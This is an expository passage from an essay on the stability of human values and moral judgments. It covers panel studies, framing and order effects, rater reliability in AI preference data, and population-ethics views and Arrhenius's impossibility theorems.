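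Researchers can instead repeat the questionnaire so soon that values have hardly had time to change. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.90 over a month. If only noise keeps that figure below 1, correcting for it raises the two-year correlation only from 0.60 to 0.67. But people may remember their answers after a month, which would make the questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Adults' values are therefore more stable than the raw correlations suggest, but how much more is unclear.

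### Do upheavals change values?

Bardi and colleagues also surveyed 135 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and asked which major events had happened to them in between. They scored each event, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points changed their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so life events accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. Tradition was the only value that clearly changed more after such events, and it didn't move in a consistent direction. The researchers suggest that a shock may make some people more religious and others less.

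Across the four samples, changes in values broadly followed the circle. When a value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to rise slightly and the opposite values tended to fall. Over one school year, for example, the high-school students on average came to care more about power and achievement and less about benevolence and universalism. Subtracting each person's average means that any rise must be balanced by a fall somewhere, but not necessarily among the opposite values.

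People's values usually shift in familiar ways, such as towards caring more about security and less about novelty. A machine's description of human values could contain errors unlike any change people go through, such as leaving out one of ten values completely while getting the other nine right. Societies may cope well with the familiar shifts but not with these errors, which weakens the comparison between people who change their values and machines that learn them wrongly.

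Some changes after a shock are temporary. In Finnish samples, the average importance of security rose after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. Each sample was made up of different people, so these averages don't show how any individual's values changed.

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies of events that included war, emigration, economic crises and education. Their largest result was for war and terrorist attacks, where conservation values changed by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect, but it came from only three samples. They reported a standard error of 5.847 for this result and attributed its size to small samples and mixed age groups. The 5.847 is probably a copying mistake, because the same number appears in their table as the test statistic and the confidence interval implies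 a standard error of about 0.16.

The figures for emigration are about 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.28 to 0.46 found in studies where only time passed. Pop and David's results therefore give no reason to think that emigrating changed people's values more than getting older did. The reported effects are also positive for all four groups of values, including opposing ones. That would make sense if the figures measure the size of a change regardless of its direction, but then random noise would also push them above zero. The studies also differed so much that the overall average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular event.

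Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite three studies of the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that major events can change values. They left out the Dutch data from 2020 because they saw no reliable way to separate the pandemic's effects from those of ageing. There is still little research on adults. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, the first systematic review of studies that used Schwartz's theory, found 19 publications on 25 adult samples.

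### Settled dispositions or lasting updates?

When an event changes a person's values, the change may last, or she may drift back to where she was. Over long periods, the difference is very large. Suppose the true correlation between people's values two years apart is 0.86. If people keep every change and later changes add to it, the correlation over twenty years is 0.86 to the tenth power, or about 0.22. If their values only fluctuate around a fixed point, the correlation is still 0.86 after twenty years.

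Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test that needs three surveys of the same people. Suppose someone scores 2 on a question in 2008 and 6 in 2010. If she has made a lasting update, the best forecast for 2012 is 6. If she has a settled disposition and her answers vary around it, the best forecast is the average of the two, which is 4. Kiley and Vaisey fitted the formula

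expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α (alpha) is a constant, β (beta) measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent of the two. φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people had settled dispositions, and moves towards 1 as lasting updates become more common.

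Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using data from 2006 to 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting updates, and most of the others showed little. On whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two surveys. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third survey. Because 147 did, Kiley and Vaisey count about 18 lasting changes. If we instead assume that people with lasting changes never switched back and that half of the others repeated their new answer, the count is 37 (37 plus half of the other 220 is 147), which is still less than 2% of the sample.

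The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting changes while political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch showed the strongest effect, largely because the president changed between the 2008 and 2010 surveys. A person may permanently change her answer to that question while judging every president by the same standards.

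Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to the same questions. They analysed each of the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases, lasting updates fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Lasting updates fitted better in every panel for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

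These results are limited because many of the questions concern opinions and habits, which reveal values only indirectly. Random errors make answers look more settled than they are, and Kiley and Vaisey's test can't detect an event that shifts everyone's answers equally in the same direction. Each panel also lasted only four years.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, challenges the view that lasting change is rare after youth. Using six long-running panels, he argues that early experiences have a lasting influence but people can keep adapting. Both views could be partly right. If 1.6% of people permanently change their answer to a question every two years, a four-year study will barely detect the change, but about 15% will have changed after twenty years.

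### Changes between generations and countries

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A change like this can happen even if no adult changes her mind. Suppose 60% of an older generation and 10% of a younger one hold a view. When the older generation makes up 80% of adults, half of all adults hold the view. When its share falls to 20%, only a fifth of all adults do.

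Kiley and Vaisey think much cultural change happens in this way, though the process differs between topics. In the years they studied, support for legalising marijuana seems to have grown mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, while many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage. The evidence on basic values is less clear. In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found clear differences between generations. For example, Millennials valued hedonism more. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed data on more people from the same panel, using a different statistical model, and found few such differences.

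Countries' values also diverged overall between 1981 and 2022, according to Jackson and Medvedev (2024), as summarised in Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift*. They used 406,185 people's answers to 40 World Values Survey questions in 76 countries. Answers about the acceptability of homosexuality and euthanasia and the importance of obedience in children were among those that diverged most. Growing wealth doesn't fully explain this divergence. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports that wealth per person rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada. Over the same period, people in Canada came to see hard work as a less important quality for children, while people in Hong Kong came to see it as more important.

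Some of these questions measure moral judgments rather than values, but the survey still supports the claim that societies can survive large changes in moral outlook. However, people who call those changes harmless are usually judging them by their current values. Many of the Americans who supported the marriage law in 1972 might have seen the change to today's society as a serious loss.

### Conditions nobody has lived in

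The longest studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe followed German adults for 18 and 26 years. Most of the others lasted less than a decade, and most of their participants lived in rich countries at peace. The participants went through ordinary changes such as marrying, changing jobs, losing relatives and growing older, so the studies can't directly show how values would change if people lived for centuries, could edit their own desires, or lived among machines far more capable than themselves.

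Stable values may partly depend on stable surroundings. Daniel and colleagues write that people tend to keep values that help them function in their environment. Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes can still change permanently if circumstances change, though they think such circumstances are rare. If they are right, a high correlation in people's values over eight years in Italy or the Netherlands is weak evidence of how people would respond to a much stranger world. Studies of migrants come closer to testing this, but migrants move to countries that already have jobs, schools and neighbours they can adapt to.

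## How much do moral judgments depend on wording, order and mood?

People's general priorities change slowly, but preference data consist of individual judgments between two answers, and these judgments are easier to change. Researchers have changed them by rewording questions, reordering cases and secretly swapping people's answers. Some judgments change even when researchers just ask the same question again a week later.

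### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone can save five lives by causing one death. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the person definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters renamed to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

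The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Almost half of the ratings moved by at least a point, but only 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The share of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points, and widespread, with 54% of participants reversing at least one of their six verdicts.

If participants had changed their verdicts because they had thought about the dilemmas, the new verdicts should have lasted, so the researchers asked a third time, again about a week later. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, compared with people who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. Most of the changes therefore don't look reasoned, although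 someone who is torn about a dilemma for good reasons might also go back and forth.

Judgments about dilemmas like these don't seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies in which people rated their agreement with general moral statements twice, and the correlations between the two ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. On this evidence, a verdict on a dilemma changes about as much in a week as young adults' value priorities change in four years (a correlation of 0.69). Part of the contrast arises because a value score usually combines several questions, so slips on single questions partly cancel out.

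Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar pattern when they asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as their years on the waiting list, how much they used to drink and how many children depended on them. Each person took part in three to five sessions, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient, and less so when some differences favoured one patient and some the other.

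If someone departs from her usual choice one time in ten, her answers on two occasions will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so these results fit reasonably well with the 14% reversal rate in the dilemma study.

### Different words for the same facts

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of how they are presented. In a well-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one person. People are more likely to approve of pulling the lever when the question is worded in terms of saving the five than killing the one, even though they know in both cases who will live and die.

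Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, because a person who would judge the same act right under one wording and wrong under another must be mistaken in one of the two cases. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that he had shown only that frames can change judgments, not how often they do. She proposed to estimate this by comparing two groups who see the same case in different frames. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other call an act right, there is a 70% chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment.

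Changing the order of cases can leave most moral judgments unchanged. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton uses as an example, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a likely defect. Participants judged three versions of the story, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% of participants thought it worse to cheat the friend than the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that the order determined 22% of these judgments and that the other 78% would have stayed the same.

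Her method gives the lowest number of changes that could explain the result. If 30% of people would switch from yes to no and 8% from no to yes, the groups would still differ by 22 points, but 38% of people would have changed their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't accurately show how far framing effects extend, and they tested four kinds of framing by giving the same people both versions. In their other study, 14% of verdicts reversed with no change of frame, so a researcher using this approach has to separate the effect of the frame from reversals that would happen anyway.

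Moral judgments can depend on the method of asking as well as the wording. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found across six studies with 719 participants that people's ranking of two actions could reverse when researchers asked for the judgment differently. This is awkward for developers, who have to decide whether raters should score answers one at a time or compare them, and may assume that both methods measure the same preferences.

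### Which case comes first

Training in ethics doesn't seem to protect people from these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two other groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One of the principles tested was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

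The same researchers found order effects again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), along with framing effects. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. Making participants pause and asking them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reports that high levels of expertise gave no apparent protection.

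The findings on philosophers make it less likely that developers could remove framing effects from preference data just by hiring more thoughtful raters. Expertise may still help when raters can check an answer, as a doctor can with a drug dose, but a philosopher judging a trolley case has nothing comparable to check.

### A bad smell and a harsh verdict

Some psychologists have claimed that a passing feeling of disgust makes people judge acts more harshly, even acts unrelated to what disgusted them. Researchers have tested this by exposing people to an unpleasant smell or taste around the time they make their judgments. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined all the experiments they could find, published and unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person who feels disgusted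 has about a 53% chance of judging more harshly than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

Even this may be too high. Experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared (−0.01). They also thought that design flaws in many experiments could have inflated the result. A later paper, *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, reported two studies with a combined 1,412 participants and again found no direct effect, nor any sign that the effect depended on how sensitive people were to their own bodily state. Disgust is therefore unlikely to be a serious source of error in ratings. These studies provide little evidence about tiredness or boredom, which are more common in people who rate hundreds of answers.

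### Defending a choice one didn't make

In the original experiments on choice blindness, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg later reversed people's answers to a survey on moral and political questions. Wu reports that participants in such studies noticed between a third and half of the reversals, but that some went on to defend the opposite of the position they had taken.

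Wu tried a similar trick on 50 people who were comparing AI answers. Each person judged 20 pairs. For four of these pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining that the "morning star" is the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, as specific and accurate.

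The experiment suggests that a rater's explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what led to it, so developers who ask raters for reasons to catch careless choices may learn less than they hope. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are arbitrary. Nobody swaps the answers on an ordinary rating platform, so developers would record the choice the rater actually made. Wu's participants also had no personal stake in the texts and could no longer see the two answers side by side. Some may have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% of them showed some form of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

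### Noisy reports or answers made on the spot?

People might hold stable values and report them with a small error each time. Or they might have no answer until someone asks, and then put one together from whatever the question brings to mind.

Experiments on preference reversals favour the second account. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose one option but rate the rejected one higher, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recount in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). If most of the reversals go in the same direction, random slips can't explain them.

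In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, but students still offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The order was therefore sensible even though the amounts were partly arbitrary. If moral judgments worked the same way, comparisons would be more reliable than scores, though the reversals that Landy and colleagues found suggest that even the order isn't always reliable.

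The two accounts have different implications for averaging. A simple model of a rating is

rating = the person's view + the effect of the question + a random slip

Suppose random slips typically move a rating by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The average of 100 independent ratings will then typically be off by 2 points (20/√100), and the average of 10,000 by 0.2. But if the wording of the question adds 5 points to everyone's rating, those 5 points stay in the average.

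The obvious remedy is to ask the question in many ways. If people have stable views, the effects of different wordings should roughly cancel, and two researchers who each choose a balanced set of wordings should get the same average. If people construct their answers when asked, the average depends on which wordings the researchers chose, and there may be no right set. Ghafouri and colleagues think such an average can still be meaningful. A rater who chooses A over B in three-quarters of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A. They distinguish her from a rater who has no preference, and from one whose choices depend on things a model should ignore, such as which answer came first.

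The experiments don't decide between these accounts for moral judgments in general. Over three surveys, a person who is torn between two views would look much the same as a person who invents a new answer every time. Framing effects rule out purely random error, but they are compatible with a stable view that people report in a biased way. The kidney study suggests that which account is right may depend on the case. People who nearly always repeat a choice when most considerations favour one patient probably aren't inventing it each time, but their answers in close cases may depend more on what they happen to notice.

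### How often do raters agree?

People who compare AI answers often disagree. In Wu's experiment, participants agreed with the existing labels in a public dataset from Anthropic, an AI company, only 56% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Wu reports that the dataset's own researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on a sample of 300 prompts and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%.

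Agreement can be much higher on other tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether an AI's response broke a stated rule, and pairs agreed 89% of the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Raters have less to interpret when they apply a stated rule than when they choose the better answer, and they can more easily give similar scores when some of the answers are obviously bad.

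Measured agreement also depends on how researchers count it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), raters compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two raters took opposite sides 10% of the time, but they gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters all agreed 81% of the time, but the scores were heavily bunched, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. If nine scores in ten were the same, three people who assigned scores at random in those proportions would all agree 73% of the time.

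There is less evidence on how often raters agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, and some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

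How consistently people repeat their own choices limits how much we can expect them to agree with each other. If two raters have the same tastes, and each repeats her own choices 68% of the time, they will agree with each other only 68% of the time. If the agreement rate between raters were 63%, differences in values would then explain little of the disagreement. The two figures come from different studies of different material, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it illustrates why a low agreement rate isn't by itself evidence that people's values conflict.

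### Noise, misunderstanding and conflicting values

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people contradicted themselves in two datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of these pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

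The researchers then examined the 44 contradictions in which the exchanges were identical. They judged that the rater probably had no real preference in 25 of them, and thought the rater had constructed a preference on the spot in another 14. They attributed four to problems with the task, such as careless reading, and only one to a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't describe ratings in general, because the researchers started with contradictions. They also used the content of each exchange to categorize it, so their method largely predetermined the finding that contradictions about greetings reflected no real preference. A rater who scores each greeting relative to the other replies on the screen could produce the same numbers.

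The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for steps to override the controls of a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ratings of paired requests with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

These errors may not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored the requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since a rater who gives nearly every request 100 will look consistent whatever she thinks about the details. The researchers say it is still unknown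 whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Repeating a question can reveal noise but not a misunderstanding. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may give the same answers every week, and they may disagree constantly without having different values. Developers could check for this by defining the word and asking again. If the raters still disagree, a difference in values becomes more likely. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), drawing on earlier research, also says that disagreement can come from ambiguity, interpretation or a real plurality of values. Wu cites a study in which raters' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons.

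A change in one person's answers can be equally hard to interpret. Many participants in the kidney study came to rely more on the consideration that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or practice may have helped them work out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that a system should ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that comes from clearer thinking, but that the two can't be distinguished from a record of choices alone.

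### Biases that raters share

High agreement among raters is reassuring only if they don't all make the same mistake. If nine people all prefer longer answers, their scores can correlate almost perfectly while they all overrate padding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data, but it doesn't measure how strong they are. Agreement rates can't measure this either, because a bias that everyone shares raises agreement.

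Researchers can measure such a bias by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same. For example, they could add a paragraph that repeats what the answer already says, or make a false answer sound more certain, and see how many more people choose it. Wu describes an old experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that shows how strong a shared bias can be. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

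Position is easy to deal with, because an experimenter can shuffle the stockings. Each pair then appears on the right equally often, so the effect of position averages out. Developers can do the same with the order of two answers or the wording of their instructions. They can't shuffle length or confidence, because these belong to the answer itself. To correct for length, they have to compare answers of similar length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. They may subtract too much, since some long answers are better because they contain more.

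Flattery is even harder to correct for, because a balanced group of raters can cancel out a political bias and still reward flattery. Suppose half of the raters support a policy, half oppose it, and each prefers an AI that agrees with them. Neither opinion gains an advantage on average, but every rater rewards an AI that agrees with whoever is asking.

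## How far apart can small differences in population ethics lead?

A score that is a few points too high usually does little harm when people are choosing between two chatbot answers, but the same error can matter far more in a choice between two futures with very different populations. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists, how many exist and how well they live. Most views in the field start from people's welfare but differ in how they combine it across people into one overall judgment.

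Suppose we can measure how well someone's whole life goes for her on a scale from −100 to 100. A life at 0 is neutral, and a life above 0 is worth living. World A contains 10 billion people, all at 90. World B contains 1 trillion people, all at 2, so their lives are barely worth living. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding which world is better, and a small change to some of them reverses the answer.

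### Six views of the same two worlds

On the total view, the worth of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare:

worth = n × Q

where n is the number of people and Q is their average welfare. World A is worth 900 billion and world B 2,000 billion, so B is better. The best argument for this view is that a life worth living is good for the person who lives it, and it seems arbitrary to count it for less because many other people exist.

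On the average view, the worth of a world is just Q, so A is better by 90 to 2. This fits the thought that B's enormous population doesn't make anyone's life go well. But *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) illustrates a strange consequence of the view with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, most people live in a hell run by tyrants, who truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than they do. On the average view, people ought to have these children, because they would raise the average.

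The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level c:

worth = n × (Q − c)

As on the total view, the value a new life adds doesn't depend on how well off strangers are. But if c is high enough, a huge number of barely good lives can no longer outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. If c is 1, A is worth 890 billion and B is worth 1,000 billion, so B is still better. The two worlds tie when 10 × (90 − c) = 1,000 × (2 − c), which gives c ≈ 1.11. If c is 3, A is worth 870 billion and B is worth minus 1,000 billion, which makes B worse than an empty world, whose value is 0.

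Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and the average. In the version by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng,

worth = f(n) × Q, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

and k is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra person adds less to f(n) than the one before, and f(n) never rises above a ceiling of 1/(1 − k). This matches the intuition that more happy people would be a great gain to a nearly empty world and a small one to a crowded world. If the ceiling is 100 billion, A is worth about 857 billion and B 200 billion. If it is 1 trillion, A is worth about 896 billion and B 1,264 billion, so the ranking reverses.

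On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In a simple version, only people who exist in both outcomes count. If A and B share no inhabitants, neither is better. If all 10 billion people in A would also exist in B, A is better, because each of them would lose 88 points in B and the other 990 billion people in B don't count. The main argument for this view is that nobody misses out by never being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022, *Population ethical intuitions*). Many philosophers accept an asymmetry, combining this neutrality about creating happy people with the view that creating a miserable person is bad.

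Finally, some views give suffering more weight than happiness:

worth = total happiness − w × total suffering

If suffering gets the same weight as happiness (w = 1), this is the total view again. Strict negative utilitarians ignore happiness and prefer the world with less suffering. The argument for giving suffering a higher weight is that the worst suffering seems to outweigh the best happiness, and few people would accept an hour of torture in return for an hour of bliss.

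Nobody suffers in A or B, so w doesn't affect the comparison. It would matter if 2 were only the average in world B, with one per cent of its people living at −100, the worst life possible, and the rest at about 3. World B would then contain 3,000 billion units of happiness and 1,000 billion of suffering. With w = 1.5, it would be worth 1,500 billion and still beat A. It would tie with A at w = 2.1 and be worth nothing at w = 3.

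### How much a small change can cost

These reversals happen when the options are nearly equal in value, so a wrong choice loses little value. Suppose the correct critical level is 1.2 and someone writes it down as 1.1. She will choose B over A, though by the correct standard B is worth 800 billion and A is worth 888 billion, a loss of about a tenth.

The loss grows quickly with the error, because c applies to every person. Raising c by 0.1 lowers the value of A by 1 billion and the value of B by 100 billion. If the correct level is 3 but the written description uses 1, a system that follows the description picks a world worse than an empty one, even though the error is only two points on a scale of two hundred.

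With larger populations, even smaller errors in c can cause large losses. A life at 2 is slightly good if c is 1.9 and slightly bad if c is 2.1. A trillion such lives are worth 100 billion on the first description and minus 100 billion on the second. For 100 trillion lives, the values are 10 trillion and minus 10 trillion, while A is worth about 880 billion on both. However close two critical levels are, a large enough population of lives between them ranks far above A on one description and far below an empty world on the other.

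The same error can look large or small depending on how the formula is written. In Ng's version, ceilings of 100 billion and 1 trillion differ by a factor of ten, but the corresponding values of k agree to eleven decimal places.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that the total view implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people who all live extremely well, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. World B is one such larger population. Life there might hold just enough joy to outweigh the pain, or it might be nothing but dull work, potatoes and background music.

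Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a worse case, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes any number of people in terrible misery. The version of B with 10 billion people at −100 is an example, since it is still better than A on the total view. Arrhenius notes that someone who gives more weight to suffering might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one.

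Replacing the total view with another may not solve this problem. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it affects every moral theory on which welfare matters at all. An encyclopedia entry, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), lists many ways to avoid the conclusion, such as giving each extra person less weight than the last or denying that "better than" is transitive, but notes that theories that avoid it often have other implications that are hard to accept.

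On the critical-level view with c = 3, world B is worth −1,000 billion. A world of 10 billion people at −90, who live in something close to constant torture, is worth 10 billion × (−90 − 3), or −930 billion. This world therefore ranks above B, even though everyone in B has a life worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and shows that it follows from any positive critical level.

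Ng's view has a similar flaw. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and one person exists, with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a worth of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives about 94. On Ng's view, it would therefore be better to create one person whose life is worse than nothing than two people whose lives are worth living.

### Why no view keeps every intuition

*Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, reports that Ng proved in 1989 that no view can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping two other attractive principles. The example shows why. If we add 990 billion people at welfare level 1 to world A without affecting the people already there, it seems the world can't become worse, because all the newcomers have lives worth living. The enlarged A has a total welfare of 1,890 billion and an average of 1.89. World B has the same number of people as the enlarged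 A but a higher total and a higher average, and everyone in it is equally well off, so B seems better than the enlarged A. If the enlarged A is at least as good as A, and B is better than the enlarged A, then B is better than A.

Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the steps. On the average view, adding the 990 billion people is bad. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a view that allows the addition but can rank an unequal outcome above an equal one. His formula counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the next person's by k, the one after that by k², and so on. If k is 0.5, two people at 50 are worth 50 + 25 = 75. A pair at 52 and 47 is worth 52 + 23.5 = 75.5, so the less equal pair is better despite its lower total. Sider rejected the view because of results like this.

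Many philosophers would give up the principle that adding good lives can't make things worse. Arrhenius therefore looked for a proof that doesn't need it. His 2011 theorem uses five conditions, all of which sound very modest:

1. Egalitarian Dominance. If two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other, then it is better. The simple person-affecting view breaks this condition when the two populations consist of different people.
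2. General Non-Extreme Priority. If enough people have excellent lives instead of barely good ones, this can make up for one person being slightly worse off. Strict negative utilitarianism breaks it, because on that view no amount of happiness makes up for any extra suffering.
3. Non-Elitism. Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level. Sider's view breaks it, because people low in the ranking hardly count when there are many others above them.
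4. Weak Non-Sadism. There is some number of people suffering so badly that adding them would be no better than adding any number of people with lives worth living. The average view, Ng's view and the critical-level view all break it.
5. Weak Quality Addition. Whatever population already exists, there is some group of excellent lives that would be at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. The total view breaks it, and so does a view that multiplies suffering by a fixed weight, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any fixed amount.

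Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Each application of Non-Elitism allows only a slight loss for one person. But by applying it repeatedly, Arrhenius shows that any number of people at a high level can be brought down to just above the level of the worst off, as long as enough of the worst off rise to join them. The conditions that protect quality are so hard to keep because a series of reasonable steps leads from a few excellent lives to a great many poor ones.

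Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 assumes that any two populations can be compared, and he discussed the reply that some can't. The later theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it does assume that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone could deny this and hold that no number of barely good lives adds up to an excellent one. Such a view can satisfy all five conditions, though a similar conflict may return when people have to choose between different probabilities of good and bad lives. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* sets out six of these theorems, and all six rely on Egalitarian Dominance, which is probably the hardest condition to give up.

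The theorem matters for anyone who wants to write down human values accurately, because a person who shares all five intuitions has no consistent ranking of populations to copy, at least if the assumption about slight steps holds. Whoever writes a ranking for her must drop one of the intuitions, and that choice may determine whether A or B ranks higher.

### Should a theory have to avoid it?

Philosophers long treated avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a test that any acceptable theory had to pass. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed, for different reasons, that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be a candidate for the correct one. Some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but don't consider it a serious fault in a theory, and others doubt that it makes sense. They didn't agree on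 which theory is correct, so their statement widens the range of respectable views.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, go further and argue that no plausible view avoids the conclusion. They think other philosophers missed this by looking at too few cases. The average view can favour B if we treat A and B as additions to people who already exist. Suppose 10 trillion people live elsewhere at −10. Adding A's 10 billion people raises the overall average to about −9.90, while adding B's trillion raises it to about −8.91. Defenders of the average view may answer that this is a different question from whether B alone is better than A alone.

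### What ordinary people think

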